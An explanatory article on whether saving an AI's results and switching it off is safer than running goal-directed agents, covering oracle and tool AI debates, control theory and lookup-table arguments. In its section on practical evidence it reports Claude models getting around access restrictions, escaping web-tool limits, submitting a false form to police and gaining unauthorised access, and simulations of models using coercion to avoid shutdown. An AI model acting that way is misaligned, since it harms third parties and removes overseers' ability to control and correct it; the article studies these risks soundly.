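# Whether stored AI outputs are safer than continuously running goal-directed systems

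## What is being compared: a file of results and a system that keeps running

People can use a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system in two ways. They can leave it running, so that it keeps taking in information and can change what it does next. Or they can have it work out a set of answers, save them as files, switch it off, and read the files from then on. The hope is that the second approach keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the danger.

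The danger comes mainly from goal-directed systems, whose behaviour an observer can best predict by assuming that they choose whatever leads to certain outcomes. If such a system were far more capable than its makers and had different goals from theirs, it might reshape much of the world before anyone could stop it, which a file of results cannot do by itself.

Under the proposal, operators give the system (the producer) a problem, such as designing a drug or proving a theorem. The producer computes a result, and the operators save it and shut the producer down. Other people then inspect the result for as long as they like before anyone uses it. The saved result is a stored output, meaning the fixed result of a finished computation, which does nothing until something reads it. An archive is a collection of stored outputs kept for later use.

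### Where the idea comes from

The proposal has two precursors. One is the oracle, an AI whose only action is answering questions. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contrasts oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on goals of their own. It also gives a political reason for preferring oracles. Political and religious groups would each want a different autonomous AI, built with their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that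 stays in its box and answers accurately.

The other ancestor is tool AI, an AI that reports what it has calculated and leaves the acting to people. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explains why he would not recommend donations to the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It describes two programs that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. The tool then summarises for its user what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions score well, whereas the agent executes A. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software keeps the calculating step separate, so that programmers can choose which second step to attach.

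In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, responding for the institute, doubted that software naturally stops at giving advice. A car's software changes the fuel mix without first suggesting it to the driver, and trading programs execute orders within microseconds. The writer Gwern Branwen later argued more generally that tools tend to become agents.

Neither idea requires anyone to switch the machine off. An oracle keeps running between questions. Under the archive proposal, people would carry out Karnofsky's first step, save the summary, and then switch the machine off.

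### One route planner in five forms

Karnofsky used Google Maps as his example of a tool. As he described it, the program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can change the settings and look again, print the route, or send it to a phone. A driver could get the same planner in five forms.

Once a planner has printed a route, its owner could scrap the planner and the printed directions would stay the same. The driver follows them open loop, meaning as a fixed sequence of steps that nothing adjusts along the way. If a bridge is closed, the driver will improvise, but then the driver is doing the planning.

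Now suppose someone saves every route. Among 10,000 towns there are just under 100 million ordered pairs of start and destination. A computer can work through them once and store the results in a lookup table, which lists each input with its precomputed answer. The user can then look up a trip that nobody has made before and get a good route without any further search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes direct optimisation, which searches for the best answer to the case at hand, from amortised optimisation, which learns a mapping from inputs to solutions. The route table is similar to such a mapping but cruder, because every entry is written out. A car could drive using the table if it also had entries for traffic and closed roads and listed the next turn for every junction. The table would then be a stored policy, a fixed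 rule that gives an action for every situation its makers foresaw.

The saved route-finding program takes up far less room than the table and contains no routes. On a disk it is as inert as the paper, but it preserves a way of searching. Yudkowsky pointed out that a planner does not check every possible route; he would have started from a standard method such as A*, which explores a network of roads using an estimate of the distance still to go. A faster variant accepts a route whose length is within a known factor of the shortest. When someone runs the program, it can search any map they load, including maps that did not exist when its programmers wrote it.

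The same route-planning program can also be kept running as a service that people query for each trip. Because it takes in traffic reports, the same request can return different routes at eight o'clock and at nine. It still doesn't control any vehicles. This is an ordinary example of what Karnofsky calls a tool, and it is also close to an oracle, a system that only answers questions.

A self-driving car feeds its calculations straight into the steering. It works in closed loop, adjusting each step to what its sensors have just registered. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already discussed connecting calculation to steering in an exchange of emails. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute, warned that a much stronger system might need very little hooking up. His example was a trivial program that keeps asking a powerful predictor which packets to send over the internet to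 lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere. The predictor only reports, but together with the program it forms a powerful optimiser. Karnofsky then wrote that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you manage to hook the car up as a "master", which he thought neither easy nor tempting. Tallinn's side had the stronger case on temptation, because companies have put self-driving cars on the road.

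The driver, the car's steering and Tallinn's little program are all executors, meaning that they turn a stored output into effects. An executor may be a person, a machine or another AI system. The five forms also show that "persistence" has two meanings. It can mean that a process continues to exist, or that a pattern continues to exist from which the process or its effects can start again. The printed route can still have effects after the planning is over, while the saved program allows the planning itself to resume.

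### Stored or running, goal-directed or not

Stored AI outputs and continuously running goal-directed systems differ both in whether a computation is still in progress and in whether they are goal-directed, and all four combinations of these properties exist.

| | Not goal-directed | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | A logarithm table | A chess endgame table |
| Running | A weather simulation | An autonomous agent |

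A logarithm table lists the logarithm of each number, and its entries don't favour any outcome in the world over another. A chess endgame table lists the best move for every position with only a few pieces left, which a computer calculated once by working backwards from checkmate. A player who follows the table wins every winnable position, and an opponent does best to treat its moves as aimed at checkmate. A weather simulation may run for months and take in new measurements every hour, but assuming that it prefers some kinds of weather doesn't help anyone predict its output. An autonomous agent takes a goal, tries a step, checks the result and tries another step.

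We therefore learn little about storage by comparing the logarithm table with the agent. A better test of storage is to compare the endgame table with a chess program that calculates its moves during the game, since both are built to win and only one is a file. Comparing the simulation with the agent isolates the effect of having a goal. Anyone who thinks of stored output as a logarithm table will attribute the table's harmlessness to storage, when it comes from the lack of a goal.

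The right-hand column needs a definition firm enough to sort cases. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer one with numbers. A variable is goal-directed towards some measure of success to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising that measure predicts it well. Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. They construct a family of imaginary mice, each with a different degree of success at getting cheese and otherwise as random as possible, and choose the one that best predicts the real mouse. Then they take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the real mouse's moves, and subtract what a coin flip would have achieved. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time:

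−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. They also prove that a system cannot be goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect. A stored endgame table therefore seems to score 0 until someone uses it to choose moves.

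Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such score is objective. They argue that it measures how well a formal model fits the system. The mouse's moves, for example, may fit several goals equally, such as getting this cheese or any cheese, now or later. This objection does little to weaken a definition based only on predictive fit, but the column's boundary is still unclear, and people can reasonably disagree about the endgame table.

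A definition of agency that includes persistence over time can also define the problem away. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that includes "temporal commitment" in its definition of intentionality and checks whether a system's actions stay consistent from one turn of a conversation to the next. A system that computed one plan and stopped might score low on such a test partly because it had stopped. Keeping the two distinctions separate avoids this.

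### How much optimisation a file can hold

Optimisation means selecting, from many options, one that scores high on some measure. Yudkowsky proposed a unit for it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Count the options that score at least as well as the one selected, divide by the number of all options, and take the base-two logarithm of the inverse:

selection strength = log₂(1 / share of options that score at least as well)

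*Towards Measures of Optimisation* works out the strength of the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, counting the outcome itself, so the share is a quarter and the strength is 2 bits. A one-in-a-million solution comes to 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* repeats that figure, then asks what a million random tries would be. The answer matters because a printed route scores many more bits if the list of options includes every pointless loop than if it includes only sensible roads. Bits are therefore useful for comparing options from the same list, but they are a poor guide to whether a route is more optimised than a protein.

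The printed route reflects just as much selection after the planner is switched off. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a bottle cap to illustrate the difference between a product of optimisation and an optimizer. The cap is a product of optimisation because its designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. By that definition, the endgame table is not an optimizer, however well it plays.

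Abram Demski thought this definition too narrow. *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes selection, which can try many options and where only the final output counts, from control, which gets one path through the world and where every step counts. A heat-seeking missile is a controller that steers by feedback and may not search. Chess programs do both selection and control, since each move in a real game is final but the program examines many options before making it. Demski remarks that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

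Demski's distinction between selection and control describes fairly exactly what an archive of single answers lacks. A printout from the route planner keeps the result of selection, but control has passed to the driver.

### Production, storage and use

A stored output goes through three stages: production, when the producer is running and searching; storage, when the result sits in a file; and use, when an executor reads the file and acts on it. Stored outputs are harmless during storage because they do nothing then, but this doesn't show whether producing or using them is safe. Anyone making a claim about their risk therefore has to specify which stage it covers.

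Within a few days, Tallinn raised worries about both producing an answer and using it. His internet program example concerns use. Before that, he had objected that the calculation itself must be safe, and that a powerful system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test its answer. In an earlier essay, which Karnofsky quotes in the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Yudkowsky had made the related argument that even a machine that only answers questions must act as a powerful optimisation process to decide what to learn and to pick out an answer from all possible ones. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as given, and that if more data would help, it can report this and suggest how to collect them. This would meet Tallinn's worry about production if programmers can build a strong system with its data held fixed,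 but in 2012 neither side could show whether they can.

Little can happen while a printed route is in storage, but anyone who copies a saved program can start the search again.

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong imagined a plan that begins with killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could work down the list. People carrying out the plan would grow suspicious and stop after a name or two, so leaving the execution to people removes that danger. But Armstrong argued that if the system producing the plans scores them by what they would achieve when people carry them out, plans that people would abandon score badly, and the search will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. The people choosing among those plans would be relying on the system's own summaries.

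## The case for storing results and switching the system off

A goal-directed system must be running to observe what happens, correct its course, gather resources, resist interruption or change itself. A stored file can do none of these things, so any danger that depends on one of these abilities ends when the operators save the result and shut the system down.

Suppose a system manages a delivery company's vans, with the goal of keeping costs low until the end of the year. It reads each day's invoices, and when a route is expensive it tries another. A bigger budget or more computing power would help with almost any version of this task, so plans that begin by acquiring them will often score well. If a manager switches the system off in June, it can't lower costs in July, so a sufficiently capable planner would give a higher score to plans in which nobody can reach the switch. If the system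 can also rewrite its own instructions, its makers learn less each month about the current version from the tests they ran in January. All of this can happen without anyone building in a wish to survive, because gaining resources, staying on and rewriting its instructions each help the system keep costs low.

Suppose the same system spends an hour writing a delivery schedule for the year, and the company prints the schedule and turns the system off. The schedule may be bad, but it will not change when the manager objects to it, and the manager can throw it away in June without resistance.

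How much this argument proves depends on the kind of harm. A system that took control of a company or a country against people's efforts to stop it would have to respond to those efforts, so the argument applies well to that danger. It doesn't apply to a design for a drug that poisons patients a year after they take it, because the drug does its damage without observing or correcting anything. The claim that files lack the five abilities is plainly true of a fixed schedule, but less plainly true of a stored policy, which gives different actions for different observations. A saved model can regain all five abilities as soon as someone starts it.

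The safety of a stored schedule also depends on who carries it out. A human dispatcher who improvises around a closed road adds little danger, since the company already relied on people to run its vans, but an AI agent carrying out the schedule could bring back all five abilities. The system that wrote the schedule also had those abilities during the hour it spent writing. Storing the schedule and switching the system off cuts the time a dangerous system is running from a year to an hour, which is a large reduction unless the system can do serious harm within that hour.

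### Steering without feedback

A simple calculation shows how much a system loses when it can't observe. A position starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at random at every step. A planner can also push it by any amount at each step, and aims to get it as close to 0 as possible after 100 steps.

An open-loop plan fixes all 100 pushes in advance. Call their total S. The final position is S plus the sum of the 100 random moves. Those moves average 0, each has a variance (its average squared size) of 1, and the variances of independent moves add up. So:

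average squared error = S² + 100

The best plan makes S zero, which is no better than doing nothing, and the typical error is then the square root of 100, or 10. A more intelligent planner can't improve on this, because the plan was complete before any of the random moves happened.

A closed-loop controller measures the position before each push and cancels any displacement. Only the latest random move remains, so the error is 1 after any number of steps. The open-loop error grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it reaches 100 after 10,000 steps.

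Some arrangements fall between storing a single plan and running the system continuously. If people go back to the producer for a new plan every 25 steps, the error grows to about 5 before each correction, and with a new plan every 4 steps it grows to about 2. A company that restarts its AI every morning to get a fresh schedule has built a slow closed loop. The company gets much of the accuracy of a continuously running system, but the restarted system also sees each day how people responded to its last plan.

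A fixed plan stored in a file steers the world less effectively than a running controller because it can't respond to surprises, but for the same reason, people can overrule it when its target is wrong. Suppose someone enters 50 where they meant 0. The controller brings the position to 50 and keeps it within 1 of that value. If people notice and push the position back by 20, the controller undoes the change at the next step. The fixed plan also heads for 50, but after a push of 20 it ends up around 30, and people can push it again.

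The size of the gap depends on how much of the future the planner could foresee. If the moves alternated between up and down, an open-loop plan could cancel every one of them and there would be no gap. A bridge design is close to this case because steel keeps the same properties after the design is stored. A plan for defeating a rival is far from it because the rival reacts. Storing a plan therefore weakens it most if it depends on outwitting people, and very little if it depends on chemistry.

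Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that when researchers examine a trial's results as they come in, they can often stop after a fraction of the participants that a fixed design would need. The essay also describes how output can change the conditions it was written for. Route planners send so many drivers down the same streets that people regularly accuse them of making traffic worse, especially in Los Angeles. A running planner can at least detect the jam and change its advice, while ten thousand printed copies of a route would keep sending drivers into it.

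### Inspection, deletion and repeated tests

Besides being weaker than a running agent, a stored file is easier to examine. It doesn't change while people read it, so one engineer can spend a month on a page and another can check the same page afterwards. Supervisors of a running agent rarely have that much time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of how agentic systems fail, includes in its definition of such a system that people oversee it much less often than it acts. A mistake may therefore influence many later steps before anyone looks.

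People can also delete a file. Deleting every copy may be hard if a thousand people have downloaded it, but the file does nothing to make this harder. An agent with access to other computers might have started more processes on them, and someone would have to find those processes before stopping them.

The gain from testing is easiest to put in numbers. Suppose a stored plan would fail under 1 per cent of the conditions it might meet. The chance that it passes 300 tests with randomly chosen conditions is

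0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a stored plan passes 300 tests without a failure, that is fairly good evidence that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time, as long as the test conditions resemble those of actual use. The calculation assumes that every test used the same plan. An agent that keeps a memory may behave differently in its three-hundredth test because of what it stored in the first 299. Testers can avoid this by restoring a saved copy before each run, but they then learn much less about how the agent will behave after a month of use. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) add in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a model which complies under one kind of oversight may not comply under another, with different tools or weaker monitoring, whereas the steps in a fixed plan stay the same however closely it is monitored.

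### What running agents add in practice

Much of the original debate took place before anyone had deployed general-purpose agents on a large scale. There is now evidence about how people use them and what goes wrong.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A "tool" here is a function that an agent can call, such as one that reads a calendar or sends an email, which is a narrower meaning than Karnofsky's. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting AI agents to other software. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. To check the sorting, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed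 with the model 81 per cent of the time. Stein estimated usage from download records, which were available for about a quarter of the tools.

| | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers have published more tools for reading than for acting, but they mostly install tools for acting. Action tools' share of usage rose from 27 per cent to 65 per cent over sixteen months. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools make up only 14 per cent of published tools but 45 per cent of downloads.

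The study also bears on whether AI systems can extend themselves. In January 2025, 6 per cent of new tool packages showed signs that an AI coding agent had helped to write them, and by February 2026 the figure was 62 per cent. AI systems therefore now write much of the software that determines what AI systems can do. People usually decide what to build, so this is still some way from a system that modifies itself.

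These download figures are an imperfect measure of use, because an agent may never call a tool that someone has installed. They also leave out the ready-made connections inside commercial chatbots and overrepresent programmers, since software work accounts for 90 per cent of downloads. Stein counts editing a file as an action, so some of the rise in action tools reflects agents that produce stored outputs, such as a program saved for a colleague to review.

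The tools and systems an agent can use determine what its mistakes can do. Stein observes that a faulty agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its users but can't act by itself. Syed and colleagues similarly write that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while the same error by an agent managing a bank account may lead to a payment that is hard to reverse.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The report sorts the cases into four groups: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services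 to escape the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

The cases fit the argument from missing abilities quite closely. To work around a restriction, a system needs feedback that one route is blocked before it looks for another. A fixed list of web requests would have failed at the first refusal. In the case of the form, the harm came from Claude directly submitting what it wrote. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news article on the disclosure, that one submission gave the police in Philadelphia false information about a murder. Had Claude saved the text as a draft, it would have reached the police only if a person had read it and decided to send it.

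According to the same news report, the company responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. It also acknowledged that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. The restriction falls well short of an archive because the models still run, but it removes all or most of one of the five abilities, for the reason the archive's defenders give.

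Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. This kind of mistake is dangerous only when a system is running, because saving a plan on a connected computer does not carry it out.

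The search for these cases also shows how hard it is to inspect a running system's work. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some transcripts. The company identified the missed set in August and found a fourth incident in it, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using an automated filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as severe. All of this review took place after the models had acted, whereas people can read an archive before anyone acts on it.

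There is less evidence that running systems resist interruption. Kasneci and Kasneci point to simulations from 2025 in which leading models used concealment or coercion to preserve their goals or to avoid shutdown or replacement. They caution that such staged tests don't establish how common this is in ordinary use. Anthropic later studied simulated agents that altered records or hid changes to code, and in that work it reported substantial progress in reducing the misbehaviour found in its original blackmail tests. The simulations show that resistance to shutdown can happen, but they are a weak basis for estimating how much risk an archive removes.

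### Gwern's objection

The main practical objection is that people will not be content with a system that only computes, even though it would be safer. Gwern argues that such systems will lose to agents because they earn less and are less capable.

The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If human review takes up half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. As programs get faster, review takes up a larger share of the total. Once that share reaches 99 per cent, a firm can make decisions 100 times faster by removing the reviewer, and it may accept a somewhat worse program in exchange.

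Human judgement may also stop improving decisions. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the players mainly picked among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, players increasingly lost through their own errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

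The other half of the argument concerns intelligence. Gwern offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, because an agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool. An agent will do as well as a tool where actions are useless and better where they help, provided it has enough data to learn which is which. The proof covers performance, but not how much damage the agent does while it is learning or what it does if it pursues the wrong goal.

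A toy problem shows why acting helps a system learn. A learner has to find a dividing line between 0 and 1, to within a thousandth, by asking which side of the line various points fall on. If the points arrive at random, it needs about 1,000 of them. If it can choose each point, it can ask about the middle of the range, discard half and repeat. Ten questions are then enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. It first reached professional level by learning to predict moves from human games. It became superhuman only by playing against itself and finding positions that no human game contained.

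This half of the objection is stronger against Karnofsky's tool than against an archive. The learner can ask its ten questions and the operators can save the location of the line, after which nobody needs the learner. AlphaGo, for example, played against itself inside a computer before its matches with people. An archive can hold the results of any amount of trial and error, if it all happened before the shutdown. The drawback is that the producer may then have to be an agent, and one that designs drugs might need to run real experiments. People can run them for it, but that brings back the delay from the economic half of the argument.

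The delay is worse for an archive than for a tool, because a tool's users can get an answer to a new question in seconds, while an archive's users have only the answers that someone thought to request before the system was switched off.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short LessWrong post, adds that good advice could itself lead to agents. When someone asks a tool for the best plan within their means, the AI may be the most effective resource they have, so the best plan may be to let it carry out the project. If the owners have only switched the machine off, a stored plan could recommend switching it back on. If they have destroyed it, the plan has to rely on other resources and will probably be worse.

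### Replies to Gwern, and what people have chosen

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that intelligence has to come from acting. His blog post *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Windows on Theory, 2023) compares a language model to a forklift, which has no plans of its own but lets a weak driver outlift a champion weightlifter. Barak argues that a model trained to continue text can similarly lend its intelligence to whoever uses it. Developers spent the vast majority of the computation behind such models on predicting fixed data, and Barak later put the share at 99.9 per cent for the chatbots of early 2023. A system could not complete trillions of training steps if it had to act in the world and wait for a result each time.

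Barak's disagreement with Gwern is narrower than it looks, since Barak accepts that people will build agents and find them useful. Barak claims that the two kinds of system will specialise, with large predictors supplying most of the intelligence and light additions turning them into agents. In the forklift analogy, Barak says, the driver may be another AI. Barak also concludes that if many agents can draw on the same model, a world of many competing agents becomes more likely than one with a single dominant agent, though it may not be any safer.

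The 99.9 per cent figure is dated, because AI companies now put far more of their computing into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score. Simulated tasks let companies do this without waiting for real-world results. Barak's point still matters for an archive, because if a predictor trained on fixed data can produce a good proof or design, operators can fill an archive without running a system that pursues goals in the world. But the reply doesn't show that people would then switch the predictor off, and a model that answers questions all day is a running system even if it isn't an agent.

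Specialisation can also mean that different kinds of system serve different markets. Gwern summarises Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. The random-walk calculation suggests where stored results could compete. An archive is useless to a high-frequency trader, who needs a new answer every few microseconds, but a mathematician who buys a proof can use it for decades and loses very little by waiting a week to have it checked.

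Another reply is that agents may be less dangerous than the argument for an archive assumes. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, reviews predictions by Karnofsky and Gwern. One contributor discusses a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the room to be certain that the cauldron is full. The contributor argues that a robot controlled by a language model would just fill the cauldron and stop when asked, because it has learned common sense from human text. The incidents of 2026 partly support this view, since the October cases did little harm. But the incidents also show Claude models going past access restrictions that a sensible employee would have respected, so the models' common sense about everyday tasks did not extend to those restrictions.

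Gwern has been right about what people would choose. Another contributor to the 2023 discussion already thought so, because developers were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could and there was a lot of money in it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. Stein's figures show the same preference among the people who install the tools.

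People have not handed all control to agents, however. In a survey that Stein cites, 68 per cent of those who had deployed agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. In terms of the random walk, they correct the course every ten steps and accept a larger error than a continuous controller would leave. Most agents also still work on software, where reviewers can read a proposed change before anyone runs it. These organisations give up some of an agent's speed to get some of the safety of stored outputs, and competition will press them to accept less of that safety as agents improve.

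## Whether a stored policy is still goal-directed

Unlike a fixed schedule, a stored policy can correct its course. In the random walk described earlier, a planner tries to keep a drifting position near 0. Someone could write the planner's responses in a table with a row for each position: at 1, push by −1; at −7, push by 7. A simple device that measures the position and follows the matching row keeps the typical error at 1, just as the running controller did. The device also resists people's corrections as firmly as the controller did. If the author of the table aimed at 50 by mistake and people push the position back by 20, the device follows the row for the new position and undoes their push.

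People can easily overrule a single stored plan, but it is harder to overrule a stored policy whose table includes a response to their interference. The device does no searching and its file never changes, yet an observer would best predict its behavior by assuming that it is trying to hold the position at 50.

### A machine that converses from a table

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case of a stored policy in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He wanted to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types to it. Two people typing in turn for an hour can produce only a finite number of conversations. Block imagined programmers listing every such conversation in which one party's remarks make sense, perhaps modeling that party on a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds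 the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with A, B and C. In a simpler version, the conversations form a tree with one stored reply to each thing the person might type at each point.

The machine would pass an hour's test, but Block judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence on display belongs to the programmers. If the machine makes a pun, one of them thought of it. Block compared it to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies that someone else thought of. Unlike the person at the other end of a radio, who hears each question before answering, the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. The producer of an archive likewise finishes its work before anyone consults the archive.

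Block thought that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, not just its makers'. The table has no such methods, so a machine whose table was recorded last year can't discuss this week's news unless the programmers update it.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott argues that Block dismissed the table too quickly. If a program could model a human mind, automatic rules for transforming programs could turn it into a table that gives the same replies, so nobody would need to write them by hand. McDermott thinks anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. The routine that looks up the rows is trivial, but he thinks people should compare the whole table with a person, not just that routine.

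Block and McDermott agree that the table's replies would be as good as those of whatever produced them, which matters more for safety than whether the table has a mind. McDermott notes that the tree is what game theorists call a pure strategy, a complete set of instructions for one side of a game. If a producer could talk a guard into opening a door, a complete table of its replies could too.

The table has weaknesses that its producer might lack. McDermott points out that a simple table is enough only if the test has a time limit, and that the judges must not compare notes, because two judges who typed the same remarks into the tree version would get identical replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

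### Where the table's competence comes from

Nobody could build Block's machine. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky worked out the size of a table for much shorter conversations, with twenty remarks of ten words each in Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. That makes 200 words in all, each with 850 possibilities:

850²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries

McDermott estimated that a lookup table for a full hour of conversation would have to cover about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ positions. The observable universe contains only about 10¹⁸⁵ of the smallest units of volume that physicists use. Tables are practical when there are few possible inputs, as in Yudkowsky's example of a table for multiplying any two numbers from 1 to 100, which has 10,000 entries.

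Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about consciousness. Some philosophers had used giant tables to argue that a thing could talk about its inner life without having one. Yudkowsky replied that a table which talks like a human is extraordinarily improbable, so we should ask how it came to exist. If someone computed it from a model of a human brain, the table is like a mobile phone, which can talk about consciousness because a person is at the other end. If someone instead generated every possible table and picked one that talks like a human, the explanation lies in whatever picked it. Yudkowsky grants that a table drawn by chance would not be conscious, but the chance is so small that nobody needs to plan for it.

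The same tracing works for competence, and the measure of selection strength introduced earlier gives it a number. Take a table with 100 rows and four possible actions in each. There are 4¹⁰⁰ ways to fill it in, and if only one of them has the best action in every row, then:

selection strength = log₂(4¹⁰⁰) = 200 bits

Those 200 bits came from whatever filled in the table, perhaps a search, a teacher or a long period of trial and error, because looking up rows can't supply them. So a simple, aimless lookup doesn't imply that the table's actions are simple or aimless. Someone who receives an unexplained table of very good moves should ask what selected them and by what standard. The same question applies to a single selected plan.

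### Telling a table from a calculation

LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* is the more general question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the internal structure of one, usually including some kind of search. A giant lookup table looks like a counterexample because it behaves like an agent without searching. A weaker conjecture requires only that the structure exist either in the system or in its history. Under that version, the table is not a counterexample if the only practical way to fill it is to run something that searches.

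An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system is a lookup table, because a lookup table can reproduce any finite set of answers. But Alfred Harwood shows in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) that an observer who also knows the program's length can sometimes rule out a lookup table.

Suppose the box gives correct outputs for 100 inputs. If it uses a table, the table must represent 100 inputs and 100 outputs, or 200 entries. It can use a short codeword for each entry and leave a decoder to turn the codewords back into full text. The codewords can't all be very short, however, or the program could no longer tell where one ends and the next begins. If the codeword for entry *i* has *l*ᵢ bits, the Kraft–McMillan inequality sets the limit:

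Σ 2^(−*l*ᵢ) ≤ 1

This works like a budget. A codeword of 1 bit uses up half of it, one of 2 bits uses a quarter, and so on. Let *m* be the total number of entries and *n*ᵢ the number of times that entry *i* appears. The table's length is the sum of *n*ᵢ × *l*ᵢ. Harwood minimises this sum while spending the whole budget, using the standard method of Lagrange multipliers, and finds that *n*ᵢ = *m* × 2^(−*l*ᵢ). The best codeword for entry *i* therefore has log₂(*m*/*n*ᵢ) bits, which makes frequent entries short. The shortest possible table has length:

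L = Σ *n*ᵢ log₂(*m*/*n*ᵢ)

If all 200 entries are different, every *n*ᵢ is 1 and:

L = 200 × log₂(200) ≈ 1,529 bits

The decoder and the search routine add to that. If all 100 inputs had the same output, its codeword would need only 1 bit and the minimum would fall to about 864 bits. Testers should therefore choose inputs with varied outputs.

A program that adds 1 to its input stays the same length however many inputs people try, while the minimum length of a table grows with each one. Harwood calculates that if a box holds a million bits and gives the right output for about 31,500 inputs, with all inputs and outputs different, it can't be using a table. For a small number of inputs, a table may be shorter than the program that computes the function.

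A commenter on Harwood's post objected that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Harwood replied that the two differ on inputs the table leaves out, and that for people and language models the possible inputs far outnumber anything they could store. A language model that holds a conversation is therefore not a table of conversations, even though it is stored on disk as a file. But a program can calculate its answers without having a goal, as the program that adds 1 does.

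*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, works out what happens beyond a table's last row. It gives the table a default action for every situation that it does not list, and then lets the environment grow. A policy's score is the sum of its chances of success over all starting states and goals. The table lists only finitely many of these, and in all the others it just repeats the default action. So however large the environment becomes:

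table's score ≤ a constant + score of always taking the default action

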